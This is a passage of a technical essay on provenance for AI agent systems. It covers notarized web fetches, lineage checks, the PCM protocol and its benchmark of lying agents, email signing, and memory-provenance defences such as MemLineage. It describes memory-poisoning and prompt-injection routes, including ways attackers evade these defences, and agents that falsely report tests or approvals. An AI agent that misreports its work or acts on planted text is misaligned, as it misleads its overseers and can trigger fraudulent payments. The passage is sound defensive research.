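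TLSNotary, a protocol from a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation, works on the same principle. Its developers say that nobody can add a witness after the session has ended, and that the proof convinces only the witness. N, the witness, knows that it didn't help G cheat, but B doesn't know this, and G and N together could invent a session. B could avoid the problem by acting as the witness itself, but not in the invoice case, because G fetches the page before B has received any request.

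N therefore acts as a notary, which takes part in the session and signs a statement that others can check later. The session's cryptography is evidence for B only if N's signature is valid and N is honest. *VET Your Agent* (2025), which applies these proofs to AI agents, also assumes a notary that follows the protocol, though it may be curious about the data.

This is still an improvement on an ordinary gateway record. G can invent an ordinary record of a fetch by itself, but it needs N's help to invent a notarized one, and N doesn't have to see the page. The improvement largely disappears if the same company runs G and N. For valuable data, TLSNotary suggests requiring statements from several independent notaries. Its developers say that splitting the notary's role among several parties in one session isn't practical yet, so G would presumably have to fetch the page once for each notary.

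The joint computation uses a lot of bandwidth. TLSNotary estimated in its documentation that, after an upgrade planned for 2025, G would have to upload about 39 megabytes for a one-kilobyte request and a 100-kilobyte response. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster alternative. The notary connects to the website, forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy, and G then proves that the traffic fits a real session. G has the complete session keys in this mode, so the notary must be sure its own connection reaches the real server. An attacker who can redirect internet traffic between the notary and the vendor can defeat this mode. Some websites may also block requests from a notary in a data centre.

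According to TLSNotary's *Introduction*, the protocol works with TLS 1.2 but not yet with the newer TLS 1.3. PSE, the lab behind it, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused and plans a production-ready version for the second half of 2026. A company could experiment with session proofs for a few important sources, but would struggle to justify one for every page an agent opens.

### A stranger's words on the vendor's page

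All of this evidence identifies a server or a domain, but a web page can have many authors. Suppose the vendor's invoice page has a box for customer questions. An attacker could post "Our bank details have changed" and a new account number there without breaking into the site. The vendor's server would send the comment as part of the page, so G's record, the vendor's HTTP signature and the notary's statement would all cover it. B could correctly conclude that the words came from the vendor's website but wrongly assume that the vendor wrote them.

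Showing only part of a page makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank customer, Bob, who wants to prove that he has more than $1,000. His real balance is lower, so he sends customer service a message containing `"balance": $5000` and then opens his list of messages in the same TLS session. The bank's server sends the message back to him, and Bob reveals just that fragment, with a valid proof that it came from the bank.

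Their remedy is to prove where in the response the fragment appeared. If the bank puts a special character before its own entries and never allows it in customers' text, Bob has to show a balance preceded by that character. A similar approach works when a data format allows each field name only once.

For the invoice, E could take the account number from a specific field in the page's structure and record in R1 which field it used. B could then refuse a number that came from the comments. This works only if E knows the layout and outsiders can't write in that field. If a page has no reliable structure, the company should trust its text no more than it trusts the least trustworthy person who can write on the page.

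R0 has the same limit. A notary would make it harder for G to invent the fetch, and an automatic signature from the web server would show that the vendor's system released the page. But B could not learn from either one who typed the account number.

### Nikon's revoked camera certificates

A camera that signs its own photographs seems a much better root than a web gateway, because the device that captures the data also makes the first record. Nikon introduced this feature for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, in firmware version 2.00 (Nikon, 2025). The signed record follows the C2PA standard used for Content Credentials and, according to Nikon's manual, can include the camera, the date and time, and the photographer.

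Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported. He took a picture with a camera that had no signing certificate and moved its memory card to the camera that had one. He then used the second camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one image and can take the first from the card. He left the lens cap on for the other shot, so it added only black. The camera signed the result, and an online verification tool from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group, accepted it.

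Nikon suspended the service and published a notice on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack then took an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw image format, inserted it into a file from the second camera, and got the first camera to sign the result as well.

Later in September, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, which included those of honest photographers. In the email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, Nikon wrote that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

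Invalidating the certificates didn't immediately stop the fake from passing. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the available verification tools could check for revoked certificates but didn't by default. When Horshack switched the check on, his picture failed. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* independently reported the flaw and the suspension.

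The camera's software signed data that its sensor hadn't captured, so the root record was false from the start, even though nobody had stolen a key or broken the signature scheme. A web gateway could fail in a similar way. Suppose G caches pages in a place where an agent can write files. An attacker who manipulated the agent could plant a false page there, and G would sign it as a fetch from the vendor. The company should therefore check every route by which data can reach G's signing code, as well as how it stores the key.

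### Dating a signature after a revocation

When a company revokes a key, it has to decide what to do with the records the key signed earlier. The creation times in those records are little help, because a thief with the key can enter any date.

A trusted timestamp comes from another party, which signs a hash together with the current time. Like a receipt from a transparency log, it sets only a latest date, so if a timestamping service signs the hash of R0 at time $T$, R0 existed by then. For an earliest date, the record has to contain something that nobody could have known sooner, such as the newest signed tree head of a public log. Together these give

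$$
t_{\text{head}} \le t_{\text{signature}} \le T,
$$

where $t_{\text{head}}$ is the time at which the log published that tree head. A timestamp on R3 also covers R0, R1 and R2, because R3 depends on their hashes.

Suppose a thief copies G's key on 10 March and the company revokes it on 12 March. On 20 March, B receives a root record dated 1 March. G may have made it that day, or the thief may have made it on 19 March and filled in the earlier date. The signature would be valid in either case. Without other evidence, B has to reject the record, along with everything else G signed with this key.

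If R0 has a timestamp from 1 March, B can accept it, because the thief didn't have the key yet. A timestamp from 11 March isn't good enough, even though the company hadn't revoked the key by then. What matters is the date of the theft, which the company may never find out. If it doesn't, it has to choose a cautious cutoff and give up some genuine records.

Camera makers have started to include such timestamps. In May 2026, Canon announced a C2PA system for news organisations that issues certificates and applies trusted timestamps (Canon, 2026). But timestamps wouldn't have preserved trust in the genuine Nikon photographs. The firmware that introduced signing on the Z6III already had the flaw, so there was no earlier period in which its signatures were reliable.

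## What does a receiver check beyond the sender's signature?

B receives C's payment request with R0 to R3 attached. It can verify only C's signature, or check every record back to the root.

For a sender-only check, B looks up C's public key, verifies the signature on R3, and compares the content hash in R3 with the request. This protects B from outsiders who alter the request or impersonate C. However, C signs whatever payment details it has, so B can't detect anything that went wrong before those details reached C. R3 also contains the hash of R2, but B doesn't use it in this check.

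### Lineage verification, step by step

Lineage verification begins in the same way and then continues to the root:

1. B parses the message strictly. It refuses repeated field names, unknown fields and numbers that programs could read differently, and it limits the number of records.
2. B verifies C's signature on R3 and compares the content hash with the request.
3. B checks that R3 names B as the recipient, and then that it hasn't accepted the same nonce before.
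4. For R2, R1 and R0, B looks up the signer in the company's registry and verifies the signature with the registered key.
5. B hashes R2, R1 and R0 and compares each result with the parent hash in the next record.
6. B checks that the company accepts G, the signer of R0, as a root for this kind of data.
7. B compares the signed depth with the number of records, and the recipient named in each record with the signer of the next one.
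8. B checks that no record has expired and that the company hasn't revoked any of the four keys. If it has revoked one, B needs a trusted timestamp from before the theft.
9. B finds the least trusted source in the chain.
10. If B lacks anything it needs for these steps, such as a parent record or a key, it treats this as a failure and doesn't pay.

Strict parsing matters even when none of the programs is malicious. Ghosh tested two verifiers that disagreed on 5 of 879 messages, all because of numbers such as 1e400, which one JSON reader treated as infinity and another rejected. If two of the company's payments agents disagree in this way, an attacker can send a bad request to the more lenient one.

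B checks C's signature before the older records so that it doesn't waste time on the history of a forged request. It checks the recipient before the nonce so that stray copies of other agents' requests don't fill its list of nonces. If B restarts and loses the list, it can't tell old requests from new ones. Ghosh's solution is for B to refuse every message signed before the new list began, so honest senders of those messages have to ask again.

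For step 9, the company assigns each record a level of trust $s(r)$ based on its signer and operation. The level of the data also depends on the record's ancestors:

$$
\ell(r) = \min\Big(s(r),\ \min_{p\,\in\,\text{parents}(r)} \ell(p)\Big).
$$

For a root record, which has no parents, $\ell(r) = s(r)$. Suppose the finance department's vendor file has level 3, the company's own programs have level 2 and public web pages have level 0. R0 then has level 0, and E, A and C can't raise it by adding signatures, so the request also has level 0 when it reaches B. If A had also used a purchase order at level 3, the request would still have level 0, even if the account number came from the purchase order. B might then hold a legitimate payment for approval.

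The table shows which step catches which fault.

| Fault | Sender-only check | Lineage verification |
|---|---|---|
| The request contains two account fields | Depends on the parser | Rejected at step 1 |
| An intruder changes the amount on the way to B | Rejected | Rejected at step 2 |
| Somebody resends an old request | Rejected only if B keeps nonces | Rejected at step 3 |
| An outsider edits R1 | Missed | Rejected at step 4 |
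| E signs a new version of R1 afterwards | Missed | Rejected at step 5 |
| C re-originates the account number | Missed | Rejected at step 6 |
| C deletes R2 and continues from R1 | Missed | Rejected at step 7 |
| A thief signs with E's revoked key | Missed | Rejected at step 8 |
| The vendor's page was false when G fetched it | Missed | Not detected, but step 9 shows that the number came from a public page |
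| C sends R3 without its ancestors | Missed | Rejected at step 10 |
| A names the wrong parent in R2 | Missed | Missed, unless the parent has to co-sign |

### Claims about what the sender did

Provenance records describe data, but C may also make claims to B about events, such as "the finance director approved this payment". C's signature shows only that C released the claim. Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol Ghosh published in October 2026, lets a sender attach evidence for such a claim. The evidence counts as proof only if someone other than the sender recorded it.

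In the paper's main example, a customer-service agent asks a payments agent to refund $120 on order 81. It claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the right server. All three claims may be false. An attacker may have steered the agent, or the agent's language model may have reported a failed tool call as a success.

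In PCM, a separate service called the attesting signer holds the signing keys instead of the agents. It runs where the agents can't interfere with it, for example on another machine. Before each tool call, the agent asks the signer, which allows, flags or refuses the call, or asks a person. The signer writes its decision to a Merkle log that the agent can't write to. To send a message, the agent submits it to the signer with the log records that support its claims and their inclusion proofs. The signer adds the time and a nonce and signs only in that agent's name. The receiver has to check the claims, because the signer doesn't.

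The log also shows who reported each result. If the agent ran a tool itself, the signer marks the result as self-reported. If a separate program, called an executor or gateway, ran the tool and reported over its own authenticated connection, the signer marks the result as attested. The signer bases the mark on who contacted it, so an agent can't change it by writing "attested" in its report.

The receiver then gives each claim one of three results. For "the tests passed", they work like this:

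| Result | When the receiver gives it |
|---|---|
| Proven | An executor ran exactly this test command and recorded a success |
| Unproven | The message has no evidence, or only the agent's own report |
| Failed | The executor recorded a failure, the evidence doesn't verify, or the command can't show whether tests passed |

A command such as `pytest || true` reports success whether or not the tests pass. A claim that relies on such a command fails even without evidence attached, so the sender can't make it merely unproven by leaving the evidence out.

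A receiver rejects a message if any claim has failed. If none has failed but at least one is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat that claim as the sender's word. A sender with altered evidence therefore has a reason to delete it, as with bad signatures in internet routing. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the verdict on all 60 was accept-unproven. As a remedy, PCM lets the definition of a request type list the claims it needs. In strict mode, the receiver rejects any message that doesn't prove them. B should use strict mode for payments.

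### A worked claim

The refund request contains the amount, 12000 cents, and the order number, 81. It also contains a grant, a signed permission for refunds of up to $200 on order 81 that expires after one hour. The claim is that Alice approved the call `grant-1`, and it includes a setting that asks the receiver to check whether her approval covers this request. The evidence consists of three records from a log with nine entries, numbered from zero:

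| Position | Content |
|---|---|
| 3 | The agent requested the grant in the call `grant-1`, and the signer decided to ask a person |
| 4 | The signer requested approval for the decision at position 3 |
| 5 | Alice approved the request at position 4 |

The payments agent checks the message as follows:

1. It verifies the signer's signature, the recipient and the nonce.
2. It checks that the signer signed the grant on Alice's authority, that the grant hasn't expired, and that the amount and order number are within its terms.
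3. It hashes each of the three records and uses a proof of four hashes to check that the record is in the log.
4. It checks that the records belong to the sender's own session.
5. It follows the identifiers from the approval to the request and from the request to the decision.
6. It checks that this approval is the one behind the grant in the message.

All of these checks succeed, so the claim is proven and the agent accepts the message. If the request were for $500, the agent would reject it because the grant's limit is $200. If the sender added "the tests passed" without evidence, the verdict would be accept-unproven.

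A receiver can't rely on the approval record alone because agents name their own calls. An agent could name a harmless file-reading call `refund-81-approved`, get Alice to approve it, and present her approval as permission for a refund. An early draft of PCM would have accepted this.

PCM can't replace lineage verification in the invoice case. Its claims cover only the sender's own session, and the receiver rejects records from another agent's session. C could prove that somebody in finance approved the payment, but not that the account number came from A's summary of a web page. The current version supports only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person gave approval, that a server was contacted, and that a file was written. B would therefore need PCM for C's statements and a provenance chain for the account number.

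### The benchmark

To test the protocol, Ghosh built a set of 926 messages, 712 of which contain lies of 16 kinds. The messages come from real runs in which agents executed tests, fetched pages from a local server, wrote files and requested approvals. The labels record what happened in each run, independently of any verifier's result.

The comparison includes models of six existing protocols. The first two are Agent2Agent (A2A) with signed agent cards and uAgents, a framework whose agents sign their messages. The third uses HTTP signatures with replay checks, and the fourth uses receipts from a SCITT transparency service. The last two, AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, use signed mandates that record who authorised a purchase.

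| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, of 712 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | 100% |
| A2A with signed agent cards | 712 | 100% |
| uAgents | 702 | 98.6% |
| HTTP signatures with replay checks | 682 | 95.8% |
| Only the PCM signer's signature | 643 | 90.3% |
| SCITT receipts | 550 | 77.2% |
| Verifiable Intent | 509 | 71.5% |
| AP2 | 504 | 70.8% |
| AP2, SCITT and HTTP signatures together | 365 | 51.3% |
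| PCM | 10 | 1.4% |

The signature-only figure of 643 makes the sender-only check look better than it usually is. It comes from checking the PCM signer's key, which the agent can't use, so a lying agent can't alter a signed message and sign it again. With uAgents or HTTP signatures, the sender has its own key, so it can sign a false message. Those rows are closer to the case where B checks only C's signature.

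A receiver can use SCITT receipts to detect records that aren't in the log, but a sender can still attach a genuine record that doesn't support its claim. AP2 and Verifiable Intent catch most false claims about permission but none of the 450 lies about tests, servers and files, which they weren't built to check. Even a combination of three protocols lacks a rule that ties each claim to a record made by someone else.

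All ten lies that PCM accepted rest on stale evidence. In five, the tests passed and then failed after somebody changed the code, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, an agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version. Showing the receiver the later failure wouldn't help, because PCM uses the best result among the matching records.

Ghosh recommends a maximum age for evidence, measured from its oldest record, since a sender can add newer ones. B could apply such a limit to R0 and refuse an invoice page that G fetched more than a few minutes ago. A planned extension to PCM would make the sender include every record from the claimed event up to the time of the message, so that the sender couldn't leave out a later failure.

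The low figure for PCM also depends on receivers not acting on claims marked accept-unproven, the middle verdict. Receivers rejected 626 lies and marked 76 as accept-unproven. A receiver that also acted on those 76 would have accepted 86 lies, or 12%. PCM proved 76 of 78 claims from honest senders, missing its target of at least 99%. In both misses, the agent reached the server and was told that the page didn't exist, but the executor recorded the fetch as a failure.

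These results need independent confirmation. Ghosh is the sole author of both the protocol and the benchmark, and modelled the six rivals from their specifications instead of running their software. Ghosh built these models after the first results, and the kinds of lies tested match the claims that PCM can check. The AP2 model rejected 63 false approvals only because the data lacked values it needed. If it had accepted them, it would have accepted 567 lies in total. An earlier version of PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Before the final run, Ghosh fixed the 13 failures that didn't involve stale evidence, so the 1.4% partly reflects how PCM handles lies Ghosh had already studied.

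One of those fixes is useful for any receiver. The earlier version accepted Alice's approval of $5 for a request of $50. The approval was genuine, but PCM left the receiver to compare the amounts. If B requires an approval from finance, its code has to check that finance approved this account number and this amount.

### What happened with email

In email, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets a mail server sign a message for its domain, and the receiver looks up the domain's public key in the Domain Name System (DNS). The signature breaks if a mailing list adds a footer. Many domains also use DMARC, a standard that lets them ask receivers to handle unauthenticated mail differently, so receivers can reject legitimate messages that have passed through a list.

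*The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019) proposes a chain of signatures as a remedy. Each handler records whether the message passed authentication on arrival and signs that record. A receiver can then see that the mailing list's server found a valid signature before adding the footer. The IESG, which approves the IETF's standards, published ARC as an experiment.

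*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) concludes that the ARC experiment is over. The cryptography worked, but receivers still had to decide which handlers to believe. That required a reputation system covering potentially thousands of forwarding services, and in ten years nobody built one for the whole internet. Receivers kept lists of approved handlers instead. They also made different choices about how many handlers to accept in one chain and what to do with broken chains or conflicting assessments. ARC worked well inside single organisations, where the operator already trusted its own servers.

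ARC also didn't show what a handler had changed. A receiver could see that a mailing list had altered a message, but not whether it had added a footer or replaced a bank account number.

Seth (2026), a participant in the IETF's discussion, disagreed that ARC failed to catch on and reported evidence of strong adoption. But wide adoption wouldn't help a receiver decide which handlers to trust. ARC is still officially experimental. In April 2026, Adams and Levine proposed reclassifying it, and a revised version of the proposal was still a work in progress in November.

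The IETF is working on a successor to DKIM. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) explains why, drawing on the ARC experiment. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) specify the successor in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, which went from its first working-group version in March 2026 to its tenth in November and is still a draft.

In DKIM2, each signature normally includes the sending and receiving addresses for that step, much like the named recipients in the invoice chain. A handler that changes a message must attach a "recipe" for undoing the change. If a mailing list adds a footer after line 40, the recipe is to copy lines 1 to 40. The receiver can then rebuild the earlier version and check it against the earlier hash.

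For A's summary, the recipe would have to contain most of the invoice text. DKIM2 has an empty recipe for body changes that nobody can undo, but a message with an empty recipe can't pass full verification. The receiver then has to decide whether to accept the message anyway, for example because it has a contract with the handler.

Clayton and colleagues also distinguish two levels of checking. A message is "provisionally verified" if the newest signature and hashes are valid and the delivery addresses match. It is "fully verified" only if every signature and hash is valid, every step follows from the one before, and no signature is more than 14 days old. A mail server may accept a message after the provisional check and finish the rest later, because it can still send a failure notice. B can't easily take back a payment, so it has to finish all the checks before paying.

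A handler can still discard the old signatures and start a new chain, which is called re-origination. However, full verification requires the first signer's domain to match the author's address, so a mailing list can restart the chain under its own address but not under the original author's without a suitable key. B's list of accepted roots serves the same purpose for payment details.

DKIM2 also has separate results for missing signatures, failed checks, permanent errors and temporary errors. After a temporary error, such as a directory not responding, the receiver can try again. B should also retry, but it shouldn't pay in the meantime.

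Even full verification doesn't settle whether a message is welcome. Clayton and colleagues leave that to each receiver.

### Does this only move trust to more keys?

A sceptic could object that B now has more parties to trust. With a sender-only check, B relies on C's key. With lineage verification, it relies on the keys of G, E, A and C and on the registry that lists them. Suppose a thief has each key with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The probability that at least one is stolen is

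$$
1 - (1 - 0.01)^4 \approx 3.9\%.
$$

However, B already depended on all four parties. E or A could have changed the account number before it reached C, and C's signature would still have been valid. With the chain, B can see who handled the number and refuse any party it doesn't accept.

The objection is stronger if B drops another safeguard because it relies on the chain. Suppose the company stops requiring human approval when an account number comes from the vendor file. A thief who can make a false number appear to come from that file then gets paid without anyone reviewing the payment. In a simple linked list, the thief needs only A's, E's or C's key to do this, so each extra signer is another target unless finance has to check and co-sign every record that uses its file.

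How an attacker could misuse a key also matters. Ghosh acknowledges that PCM moves trust from the agent to the signer. But the agent reads web pages and emails, so an attacker can steer it with text. The signer only has to decide on tool calls, record them, sign messages and permissions, and hand out evidence. An attacker who steers A can make it request a harmful action, but can't make the signer record a failed test as a success. If A had its own key and wrote its own records, the same attacker might control those too.

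The signer is a single point of failure. In the current version of PCM, one key signs messages, permissions and the log's tree heads, so a thief with that key can impersonate any agent and forge approvals. Witnesses help against false tree heads but not against false messages or permissions. Receivers also rely on the executors. If an executor recorded a web request under the name of the tool that runs tests, a successful request could pass as a successful test.

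Inside one company, somebody can decide what each of the four signers may vouch for. For example, G may record web pages but not approve bank details. If the chain also passes through the vendor's agents and their suppliers, B has to judge signers that nobody at the company knows. Email receivers had the same problem with ARC and resorted to lists of approved handlers, so B would probably have to hold those payments until a person confirmed the details.

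## What happens to the chain when a language model rewrites the data?

R2 correctly records that A released a summary and gave R1 as its source. If B has a copy of the invoice page, it can search the page for the account number, but it can't check in the same way whether A left out a warning, mixed up two vendors or repeated a sentence that an attacker had planted. A summary may share no wording with its source, its hash has no relation to the source's hash, and running the model again would usually produce different text. A's signature would be valid even if the summary were wrong, because A did write it.

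The link to R1 survives only because A's software stored it. That is easy when A passes a summary to C a minute later, but harder in long-term memory. Suppose A makes a note about the vendor in March, condenses its March notes in April, and uses the result in May. At each step, the software has to record which earlier texts the model was given. If it fails to do so once, the resulting note has no parent, and the false account number can no longer be traced to its source, even though nobody forged a record.

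Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often models misattribute outside content when they condense what they have read into notes. They used six fairly small open models and a prompt that asked for helpful notes without tracking sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a test suite for agents with banking, messaging and travel tools, 96–100% of the malicious items became notes that presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something like a confirmation. The agent didn't always act on these notes. With one model, 99% of the items became such notes, but only 8% led to the harmful action. Notes the agent didn't act on stayed in memory, where a later task could still retrieve them.

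Asking the model to mention sources in its notes didn't solve the problem. In one set of synthetic cases, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with such notes and 87% without them. This is another reason to store the label outside the text.

### How derived data gets its label

Under the rule in the previous section, each record gets the lowest trust level assigned to it or any of its ancestors. This rule comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces to Denning's 1976 work. An early version for language models, *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), treats combined information as trusted only if all its sources are trusted.

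The sources include anything that influenced the choice of data, even if none of its words appear in the result. Suppose the invoice page names the wrong vendor, and A then copies that vendor's account number from the finance department's file. The number comes from a trusted file, but the web page determined which number A copied. *SPA* (2026), a system that tracks labels across an agent's tasks, therefore includes the label of the control context, which is the data that decided whether and how a step ran:

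$$
\ell(y) = \min\big(\ell(x_1), \dots, \ell(x_n), \ell(c)\big).
$$

Here $y$ is the new data, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are its inputs, and $c$ is the control context. (Labels for secrecy work the other way round, so a summary of a public page and a secret file is secret.)

The code of an ordinary program shows which inputs each result uses, but a language model doesn't show which inputs it drew on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls passing labels through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output has to take the labels of all the inputs. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), this is sound but may be overly conservative. If A has the invoice web page, a purchase order and a calendar in its context, even a sentence about the calendar gets the web page's level.

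Xu and colleagues apply the rule to single claims, such as an account number, instead of whole notes. For a claim $q$,

$$
\mathrm{auth}(q) \preceq \min\{\mathrm{auth}(o) : o \in \mathrm{supp}(q)\},
$$

where $\mathrm{supp}(q)$ contains the observations that support the claim and $\mathrm{auth}$ is how much authority each one has. If the software can't determine which of several observations supports the number, it keeps them all and uses the least trusted.

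Under these rules, rewriting cannot raise a label, so legitimate outside information needs another way to become trusted. *PerMIT* (2026), another memory system, shows the untrusted text to a reviewer. If the reviewer accepts it, the system writes a new, trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted. This works well with an append-only chain because the acceptance can be added as a new record with its own signer.

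### Weighted parents in MemLineage

Labelling everything in the context is safe, but it soon marks most of an agent's memory as untrusted. MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) tries to count only the texts that influenced a new memory entry. It signs every entry and lists the entry's parents, much like the invoice records, but gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how strongly it influenced the entry.

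Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights. The software can give every text in the context a weight of 1. It can have a second language model, the judge, score each text's influence. Or it can add up the writing model's attention to each text, which requires access to that model's internals. They leave tests of the attention method to later work.

Each entry also has a trust label from 0 to 3. MemLineage uses higher numbers for less trustworthy data, so its scale runs in the opposite direction to B's levels:

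| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted, such as an entry the user wrote |
| 1 | Derived from trusted entries |
| 2 | Derived from untrusted entries |
| 3 | External, such as a web page |

The label of a new entry $c$ with parents $P_c$ is

$$
\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\cdot \mathrm{trust}(p),
$$

where $w(p,c)$ is the parent's weight and $\tau$ is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The entry therefore takes the worst label among the parents that count.

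Suppose the invoice text has label 3, the purchase order has label 0, and the threshold is 0.3. If the judge gives the invoice text a weight of 0.8 and the purchase order 0.6, A's summary gets label 3. If the judge gives the invoice text only 0.2, the rule excludes it and the summary gets label 0, the same label as text the user typed.

Ouyang and Hou prove a theorem, Untrusted-Path Persistence, about longer chains. If a series of entries $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_k$ starts with one that has label 2 or 3, and each entry is a parent of the next with a weight above $\tau$, then the last entry also has label 2 or 3. The proof is by induction. At each step, the previous entry counts towards the maximum, so the new entry's label is at least as high.

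The theorem follows almost directly from the rule and depends entirely on the weights. If the judge underestimates the outside source's influence even once, the theorem doesn't apply to the entries after that step. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this condition but don't prove that any method of setting weights meets it.

### Five rewrites and one threshold

To test how the threshold interacts with repeated rewriting, Ouyang and Hou replaced the judge with a script whose confidence falls at each step:

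$$
w_k = 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,k-1}.
$$

Each weight describes how much one entry influences the next, and the rule compares each weight with the threshold separately. So the label from the web page reaches the fifth rewrite only if all five weights are high enough.

| Rewrite | Weight | Above 0.10? | Above 0.30? | Above 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
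| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |

The smallest weight is about 0.216, so any threshold below that, such as 0.20, keeps the label. Ouyang and Hou advise a threshold of at most 0.10 for five rewrites because they tested 0, 0.10, 0.30 and several higher thresholds, and 0.10 was the largest that worked.

A higher threshold makes the rule more lenient, because the rule then ignores more parents. A company that tested only one rewrite might choose a threshold of 0.80, since the first weight is 0.90, and would lose the label at the second rewrite.

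The weights in this exercise come from a formula. Ouyang and Hou consider the pattern realistic, but they didn't measure how a real judge scores successive summaries. A real judge could fail to detect the source at the first rewrite, or detect it every time. A company would have to measure this on its own data before relying on any threshold.

### Three attacks on an agent's memory

Ouyang and Hou ran MemLineage against scripted versions of three attacks. In the first, the attacker writes a poisoned entry with a key that isn't in the registry. In the second, the poisoned text arrives by a route the agent accepts, such as a message from another agent, and the agent's software stores it under the agent's own key. In the third, the attacker only plants text in an outside source. The agent reads the text, writes a summary and signs it as its own, and later retrieves that summary for an unrelated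 task.

The table shows the share of attacks that led to a forbidden action, with 1 meaning that the attack always worked.

| Defence | Entry with an unknown key | Poisoned entry under the agent's key | Outside text that the agent summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures and a log | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full MemLineage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Signatures stop an outsider who writes to the memory directly. They don't help in the other two cases, because the agent's signature is valid and nothing in the entry shows where the content came from. MemLineage keeps the outside source's label, so its action gate (covered in the next section) refuses the action.

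The zeros are weak evidence of how well the system recognises influence. The test used no live language model and gave every parent a weight of 1, so a low score could not cause the label to be dropped. The test shows that the program applies the rule correctly when it knows all the parents.

A small trial with live models comes closer to normal use. In one session, the model summarised an untrusted vendor document into memory. In a second, it saw only the summary and could send an email that the attacker wanted sent.

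| Model | No defence | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 25% of 20 trials | 0% of 20 trials |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% of 10 trials | 0% of 10 trials |
| gpt-5.2 | 0% | 0% |

With so few trials, the 95% interval around MemLineage's observed rate of zero extends to 16% for the first model and 28% for the second. The third model never tried to send the email, so its trials didn't test the defence. The results are consistent with the scripted test but can't establish how often MemLineage would fail.

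### When the ancestor goes missing

If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the new entry "trusted". Ouyang and Hou argue that the rule shouldn't assume an untrusted ancestor without evidence. But a weight may also be low because the judge made a mistake or an attacker misled it, and for a payment, wrongly trusting an entry is much more harmful than a false alarm. Ouyang and Hou note that a company can change the default to "derived from untrusted entries" and accept more false alarms.

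The judge is an obvious target because it has to read the attacker's text to score it. MemLineage passes each candidate text to the judge as quoted data, with an instruction not to follow any commands in it, and cuts the text to 2,000 bytes. As a result, the judge would not receive an account number near the end of a long invoice page. If the judge can't be reached, the software assigns a low weight. Ouyang and Hou describe this as the safe choice, but under their rule a weight at or below the threshold removes the parent from consideration.

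They also tested what an attacker who knows the system could do, with a threshold of 0.30:

| Case | Weight of the outside source | Did MemLineage stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a note without listing the parent | None | No |
| Trusted texts take most of the credit | 0.20 | No |
| The outside text gets more of the credit | 0.50 | Yes |
| One summary | 0.90 | Yes |
| Five successive summaries | 0.22 at the last step | No |

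The first failure can also happen by accident. MemLineage's software can fill in parents automatically from the agent's most recent retrieval. If A retrieves the invoice, looks up a calendar entry, and then writes its note, the note's parents would presumably include the calendar entry but not the invoice, even though both are still in the model's context. A safer program would record everything that has entered the context since the session began.

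Stricter settings stopped all three failures. The system can refuse sensitive actions based on notes without parents, count every parent with a weight above zero, or use a lower threshold for repeated summaries. The refusal rule also blocks a reminder that the user wrote directly, which has no parent either. Counting every positive weight still allowed all four harmless tasks that Ouyang and Hou considered. But a real judge may give every text a small positive score, and this setting would then label nearly everything in the context as an influence.

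Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested a defence modelled on MemLineage with eight language models. Laundering still succeeded 47% of the time, averaged over three methods. In one, the agent summarised the attacker's text. In another, a trusted tool repeated it, and in the last, several untrusted sources repeated the same claim. A further test with three models compared the two defaults for cases in which the software can't establish the ancestry:

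| Default | Success through the agent's summary | Success through a trusted tool | Legitimate actions allowed despite unclear ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the entry | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| Refuse to act on it | 0% | 74% | 0% |

The entry has a clear, trusted parent, so the stricter default doesn't stop the trusted tool. But the entry doesn't link the tool's answer to the web page behind it. The same thing would happen in the invoice chain if the company gave E's output E's own level and ignored R0.

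Louck proposes labelling data by the channel it arrives through. Every later text, including the output of tools that received untrusted input, then inherits the least trusted label. In the tests, none of the three attack methods succeeded against this defence. The labels also survived in Mem0, a memory product whose language model rewrites entries as it stores them, because the monitoring program kept its own list of origins. There, the attack succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without the defence and in none with it.

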